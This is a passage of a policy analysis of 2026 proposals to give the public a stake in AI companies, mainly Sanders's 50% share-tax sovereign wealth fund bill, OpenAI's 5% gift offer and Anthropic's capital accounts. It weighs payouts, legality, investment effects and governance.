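Independent managers would help too, but only with investing. Alaska has a separate corporation, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, to invest the money and an outside firm, KPMG, to audit it. The worst fights have been about spending, over which the managers have no say. The corporation's board chair, Jason Brune, pointed out in *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2025) that a simple majority of the legislature can spend the earnings reserve.

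Congress would have even more freedom over a public AI fund than Alaska's lawmakers have over theirs. Alaska's constitution bars them from spending the principal, but if an ordinary federal law set up the AI fund, any later Congress could change the payout rate or spend all the money. Only a constitutional amendment could prevent that, and amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states. A universal dividend might be a more practical safeguard because, as Hammond argued, millions of people would notice if it stopped. Payments only to displaced workers would be better targeted, but fewer people would have a reason to defend the fund.

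## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would let Congress spend the fund's money on direct payments to all Americans and on health care, education, housing and the environment. The bill reserves none of it for people who lose work to AI, so Schena's complaint about the income from the existing stakes would largely apply to this fund too.

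### Which companies would pay

A company would owe the tax if it had more than $200 million a year in gross receipts, broadly its total sales, from these kinds of business:

- **AI data centers.** A site counts if its owner develops or runs AI models there at scale. It can also count without any AI if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or very high-powered server racks.
- **AI computing infrastructure.** This means chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for such data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale.
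- **AI services.** This means developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train, roughly the scale of the best models of 2023. The Treasury would adjust the threshold every year as training methods improved.
- **Advanced robotics.** This means researching or making machines that use AI to work with some independence from people.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes the bill as a tax on gross receipts, but receipts only determine which companies have to pay. Its headline also calls the $1,000 a monthly payment, but it would be yearly. The bill would cover many companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among them.

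Intel would probably also qualify, because it makes chips for data centers. On a literal reading, it would have to issue the Treasury enough new shares to make up half of the company. The government's existing 9.9% stake would shrink to about 5%, so the government would own about 55% in total.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the fund would receive shares only in that part. The separated AI company could not share directors, form joint ventures or make loans with a company outside AI. Axios compares this to dividing a company into online and offline businesses in 1998, just before the two became impossible to tell apart. Intel, for example, would have 90 days to separate its data center chip business from its PC chip business.

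The AI company also could not be "held by" a business that does anything else, but Sanders did not define "held by." If the term covers minority stakes, Microsoft would have to sell its shares in OpenAI.

### How the stock would change hands

Companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from a center-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the fund. The existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares but would then own half of the company.

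People saving for retirement would bear part of the cost. A retirement account with $20,000 of covered stock would lose $10,000, and the proposed payment of about $1,000 a year would take roughly ten years to make up for that. People who own no shares, and most who own only a few, would gain from the first payment. The richest tenth of households own the great majority of American shares, so the bill would still move wealth mostly from rich to poor.

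Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but that describes only the shares that exist when a company first qualifies. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose a covered company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion by selling new shares. It is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must own half:

| Owner | Before | After |
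|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | none | $10 billion |

Every dollar the company raised by selling stock would cost its earlier private shareholders 50 cents. This matters a great deal because AI companies pay for data centers partly this way. A company could borrow instead, but debt would make it more likely to fail in a downturn.

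Avoiding the tax itself would be harder. A company that underpaid would owe shares as if the rate were 60%. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its original shareholders still owned more than half of it, unless it had substantial business in its new country.

### Votes, directors and the payout

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would run the fund. The president would nominate the members from seven lists, four written by the Senate majority leader and three by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the Sanders office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls them bipartisan. But senior members of the minority party would have only a right to be consulted on five of the seven seats.

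The safeguards on individual commissioners would be stronger. Commissioners would have to sell any AI stock they owned. They could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and could not work for one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for misconduct, neglect or inefficiency.

The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many company directors as those shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals do not include earning a good return, whereas a fund that follows the Santiago Principles invests on commercial merit. Other shareholders could not sue the directors it appointed for acting against a company's financial interests.

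Sanders wants these powers at least as much as he wants the money. He told reporters that the fund's representatives could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority. To pass one, it would need support from at least one other shareholder, which would rarely be difficult to get.

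The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. It would average the month-end values of a single year, whereas Alaska averages over five years, so payments would follow share prices much more closely than Alaska's do. Nobody would know the exact amount until the year ended.

The payment also would not be automatic. The bill only authorizes Congress to appropriate 5%, although the summary states that the fund "will" distribute that much. Congress would have to vote for the payment every year and could approve less, as Alaska's legislature does.

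The bill provides only that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, although Axios and Roll Call both report that the fund could not sell them at all. The commission might therefore be free to sell for other reasons. It would still have little chance to diversify, because the bill gives it no power to buy other companies' shares, and under the tax code's general rule for trust funds, spare cash goes into US government bonds.

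The payments would therefore have to come from company dividends. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Large American companies as a group pay dividends of about 1% of their market value. At that rate the fund would collect $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

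Fortune reported that the bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It went to committee as S. 4825 the same day, June 18, and was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It had not become law by early December, a month before it was due to lapse.

### OpenAI's offer of a gift

OpenAI's plan is much smaller and less detailed. In April 2026, the company published a set of ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. It described the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

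According to passages Futurism quotes from the paper, policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide the fund's first assets. The fund could then buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. This is a better investment plan than Sanders's because the fund could still make money if the businesses using AI gained more than the developers. But the plan doesn't specify how much money would go into the fund or who would run it.

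The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on July 2 that the company was in early talks with the government about the stake. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing, and the two sides had not agreed final terms. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that Altman had also suggested that other leading AI companies each give 5%. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the government had announced a deal.

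OpenAI has an interest in making such an offer. A 5% gift would cost its shareholders a tenth as much as Sanders's tax and might make Congress less inclined to take more. If competitors made the same gift, OpenAI would also not be at a disadvantage. The offer could still benefit the public, but OpenAI's interest in it is a reason for the government to negotiate over the percentage.

### Anthropic's capital accounts

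In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed personal accounts in its *Economic Policy Framework*. The federal government already provides children with investment accounts, known as Trump Accounts, and deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults and to workers in jobs that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move to a new job.

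The accounts can currently hold only index funds, which spread money across many companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter page on the same plan, proposes allowing a wider range of investments, and the framework suggests adding shares in AI companies.

Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes between giving people assets of their own, which it calls universal basic capital, and having the government own the assets in a sovereign wealth fund. A later Congress that wanted the money could cut a fund's payout in one vote, but would find it much harder to empty millions of private accounts. The owners could still sell their assets, though, which is why Epoch AI mentions limits on selling.

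Accounts also take years to build up. A deposit of $1,000 that grows at 5% a year becomes about $2,400 after 18 years, which might pay for a training course but would not replace a salary. Anthropic itself writes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. It recommends longer and more automatic unemployment benefits for unemployment at about 10%.

The framework includes a sovereign wealth fund only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds any historical peak, as one of several candidate policies that Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate". Sanders's bill overstates the company's support when it quotes earlier material and lists Anthropic among industry leaders that support a fund. Anthropic's earlier list of ideas did include such funds, but the company cautioned that the ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

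Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Anthropic also committed $200 million to economic policy research and $150 million to early-career fellowships. It has not publicly offered the government any stock.

### What Trump and Vance have said

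Trump has been warmer toward a public stake than most Republicans. On June 5, he said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He spoke of giving the public "pieces" so that Americans would become partners in the industry. He was still promoting the idea later that month, TechRadar reported (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

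Vance, who preferred "pre-distribution" to cash, confirmed that Trump supported giving Americans a stake, Tom's Hardware reported. Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the profits arrive, rather than taxing the profits and sharing out the proceeds afterwards. It is much closer to Anthropic's accounts than to Sanders's annual payments.

The White House has not settled on a method. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving citizens shares in these companies. Semafor reported that Altman first imagined a mix of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had discussed a "national and economic security fund". That fund would hold investments Japan and South Korea promised in trade deals, so it would do little for displaced workers. By early December, neither Trump's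 nor Vance's remarks had led to a deal.

### What each person would receive

The table applies a 5% payout to three possible holdings and divides the money among 340 million people. The middle row uses The Fulcrum's estimate of what 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth. The last row uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

| Holding | Value | Annual payout | Per person | Per person after prices halve |
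|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 | $515 |
| 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $40 billion | $118 | $59 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.26 | $3.13 |

OpenAI's gift alone could not support a meaningful dividend. If the government instead put the shares into personal accounts, each American would get a one-time amount of about $125.

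But the same $2.1 billion is more than the roughly $1.4 billion a year that people may be losing because of the layoffs that companies have attributed to AI so far. A stake far too small to pay everyone could therefore compensate all of those workers, if the fund could raise the cash.

Sanders's $7 trillion figure represents half the value of the companies, so together they would be worth $14 trillion. His Senate office bases the figure on "current valuations", but neither its press release nor its summary of the bill lists the companies or shows the calculation. The valuations of the top AI labs, which Gizmodo reports as the source, can't fully explain the figure, because it would take more than 16 companies worth as much as OpenAI to reach $14 trillion.

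The $7 trillion estimate from Sanders's office must also include chip and cloud companies. The six companies in The Fulcrum's estimate are together worth about $16 trillion, but that includes their businesses outside AI, which the bill would leave with their current owners. The $7 trillion therefore depends on how much of a company like Microsoft or Google counts as AI, and Sanders's office hasn't explained how it decided that.

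The tax would also change the share prices used in the estimate. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a company if a commission with no duty to make a profit held half the votes. If this reduced prices by 20%, the fund would start with $5.6 trillion and pay about $824 per person.

The $515 in the table applies once prices have been low for a full year. If prices halved midway through a year, the average value would be $5.25 trillion and that year's payment would be $772. This would take 7.5% of what the fund then had, and the companies would have to pay it in cash just after their shares had lost half their value.

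Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would lose no money of its own because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would own half of the companies and so would bear half of the loss. That loss would affect families that had come to rely on the payment and any housing or health program that the fund supported.

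### The case for owning shares

The main moral argument for a public stake is that AI companies built their products from other people's work. An essay on taxing AI from LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, argues that the public should share in the profits as a co-owner because the models would be worthless without its data. Sanders makes the same argument in his bill, where he calls AI a "public resource" that draws on books, art, journalism, scientific research and conversations.

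This is a good reason for the public to receive something, but it doesn't show that half is the right share. It also fits some of the covered companies badly. Nvidia built its business by making chips, not by training models on novels, yet it must account for a large part of the $7 trillion. People outside the United States, who also wrote much of the training data, would get nothing.

Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits. A company that reports a loss owes little or no profit tax, even if its value has risen by hundreds of billions of dollars. A shareholder gains from that rise immediately, at least on paper. A public fund with the right to sell could turn some of the gain into cash years before the company made a profit, although Sanders's fund could not rely on selling shares.

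The LPE Project essay also argues that ownership would give the public a voice in decisions that affect everyone, which goes further than what OpenAI and Anthropic propose. With a vote, the public might be able to stop a company from selling a product that puts people out of work, while a dividend would only give them a share of the profits.

### Whether the tax would be legal, and its effect on investment

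Critics call the bill a seizure of property. The Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and existing shareholders would receive none. Supporters can reply that Congress has broad power to tax and courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking.

It isn't clear that a court would accept this as an ordinary tax, because companies would have to pay it in their own stock. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had taken property when it required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The bill's sponsors could answer that the raisin program was not a tax, but they would also have to defend the label "excise", which normally means a tax on an activity. If a court saw this as a tax on property instead, the Constitution would require Congress to divide the burden among the states by population, which would be unworkable.

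A voluntary gift like OpenAI's would avoid nearly all of these questions, as long as the company's board properly approved it. The Intel lawsuit shows how quickly people doubt that a deal was voluntary when the government has leverage.

The effect on investment is the more serious problem. Economists often favor one-off taxes on existing wealth because investors can't undo investments they have already made. But Sanders would also tax every future company that passed $200 million in sales. Suppose an investor can put $15 million into a startup that has a one-in-five chance of being worth $100 million to her. The expected value is $20 million, so the investment makes sense. If the government will take half of the stock of any company that succeeds, the expected value falls to $10 million, which is less than she would put in.

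The threshold would also give companies a reason to avoid growing or to sell themselves to a foreign buyer, and some would do so, because a company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing while one with $201 million would give up half of itself. American Action Forum warns that consumers and businesses would lose new products as a result. It doesn't estimate how many, and no country has tried a comparable tax on this industry. Still, it seems clear that a 50% transfer would reduce the number of new products. By contrast, a one-time 5% gift would reduce an investor's return by only a twentieth.

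### A regulator that owns shares

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier object that public ownership would tie the government's interests to company profits, though they do not reject a fund outright. They expect a fund to give officials a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage businesses to use AI even where it is unsuitable.

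The government already has a weaker version of this conflict, because it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 50% stake would make it worse, though perhaps less than the size of the stake suggests. Suppose the commission blocked a harmful product that would have added $100 billion to a company's value. The fund would forgo $50 billion, and its annual payments would be $2.5 billion lower, or about $7 per person. Few voters would demand a dangerous product for $7 a year, but Treasury officials would notice the total loss.

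Strong rules can reduce political pressure on a fund. The Hoover Institution points to Canada's CPP Investments, which manages more than C$700 billion of pension money. An independent process selects its directors, its assets are separate from the government's finances, and politicians need broad agreement among the provinces to change the law that governs it. Sanders's commission would have some of the same independence, but an ordinary vote of Congress could remove that independence.

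American Action Forum is also concerned that the fund could reduce competition among AI companies. Federal law generally bars a person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because rivals with shared directors may stop competing. The fund would have directors at every large AI company, all with the same instructions. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rivals compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

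If someone did enforce it, Sanders would have trouble reaching his goal of letting the public slow AI down. If the commission held back only one company, competitors would take that company's customers, a problem that Anthropic's framework also describes. If it held back all of them together, it might break the bill's ban on coordination. An ordinary safety law would bind every company equally without requiring the government to own any of them.

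### When stock brings no control

Owning stock in a company does not guarantee influence over it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had filed that month to go public with an unusual share structure. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The founders hold, through a separate company, one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

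If the government bought half of Anthropic's other shares, it would have about 25% of the vote on those matters and could not choose most of the directors. If it bought 5% of those shares, it would have about 2.5% of the vote. The founders could give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do, and still keep their control.

Sanders anticipated arrangements like this by requiring companies to issue new shares in every class, regardless of their own rules. Anthropic would presumably have to create a second special share and divide the 50.1% of votes between the two. The fund would then have half of those votes and half of the ordinary ones. The effect on the trust's power to elect directors is less clear.

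The public terms of OpenAI's proposed gift include no such protection. A government that accepted it might get income but no say in the company. That could be an advantage for a fund that exists only to pay people, since a shareholder without votes has less opportunity to interfere, but it would not serve Sanders's other purpose.

### Whether the fund would insure workers

Futurism objects that OpenAI's idea would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. The best answer is that the fund would work as insurance, paying out more when AI takes people's jobs. This insurance would fail if competition passed the profits on to AI's customers, or if the layoffs came in a recession, when share prices usually fall.

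Share prices also move when investors change their expectations, which may be long before anyone loses a job. If investors in 2026 already expect AI to replace millions of workers, the $7 trillion includes the profits they expect from it. The fund would receive that value at the start, and its shares might hardly rise when the layoffs came. The fund would gain then only if displacement were more profitable for AI companies than investors had expected.

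Even a large rise in share prices would not help displaced workers much if the fund paid everyone equally. Someone who loses a job with average pay and finds another paying 10% less earns about $6,800 less a year. Sanders's payment would replace about 15% of that. To cover all of it, the fund would have to grow from $7 trillion to about $46 trillion.

Payments would be much larger if they went only to displaced workers. If the fund divided its $350 billion among the 15 million people in Goldman's projection, each would receive about $23,000 a year, or more than $11,000 if share prices halved. The fund could therefore insure displaced workers fairly well even if AI stock did badly, which it could not do by paying everybody, even if the stock did well.

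### A tax that rises with unemployment

A House bill from the summer of 2026 would insure workers more directly. The bill, which counts Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor, would tax major AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that they often charge for. The tax rate would rise automatically if unemployment did, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and child care, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune.

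This tax would not depend on share prices, and it would raise cash even from companies that make no profit. It would not change who owns them, so it would avoid most of the arguments about property and control. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so the companies would pay more in an ordinary recession. The public would also get no share of any increase in the companies' value.

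Congress can combine a fund with other policies. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine several scenarios with different combinations of growth, inequality and job loss, because they consider the nature, timing and size of AI's effects highly uncertain. A fund would be most useful if AI companies became enormously profitable, while unemployment benefits and a tax like Casar's would still help if they did not. Congress could accept donated shares now, let the fund sell them gradually to buy other investments, and rely on the tax if unemployment rose before the fund had grown.
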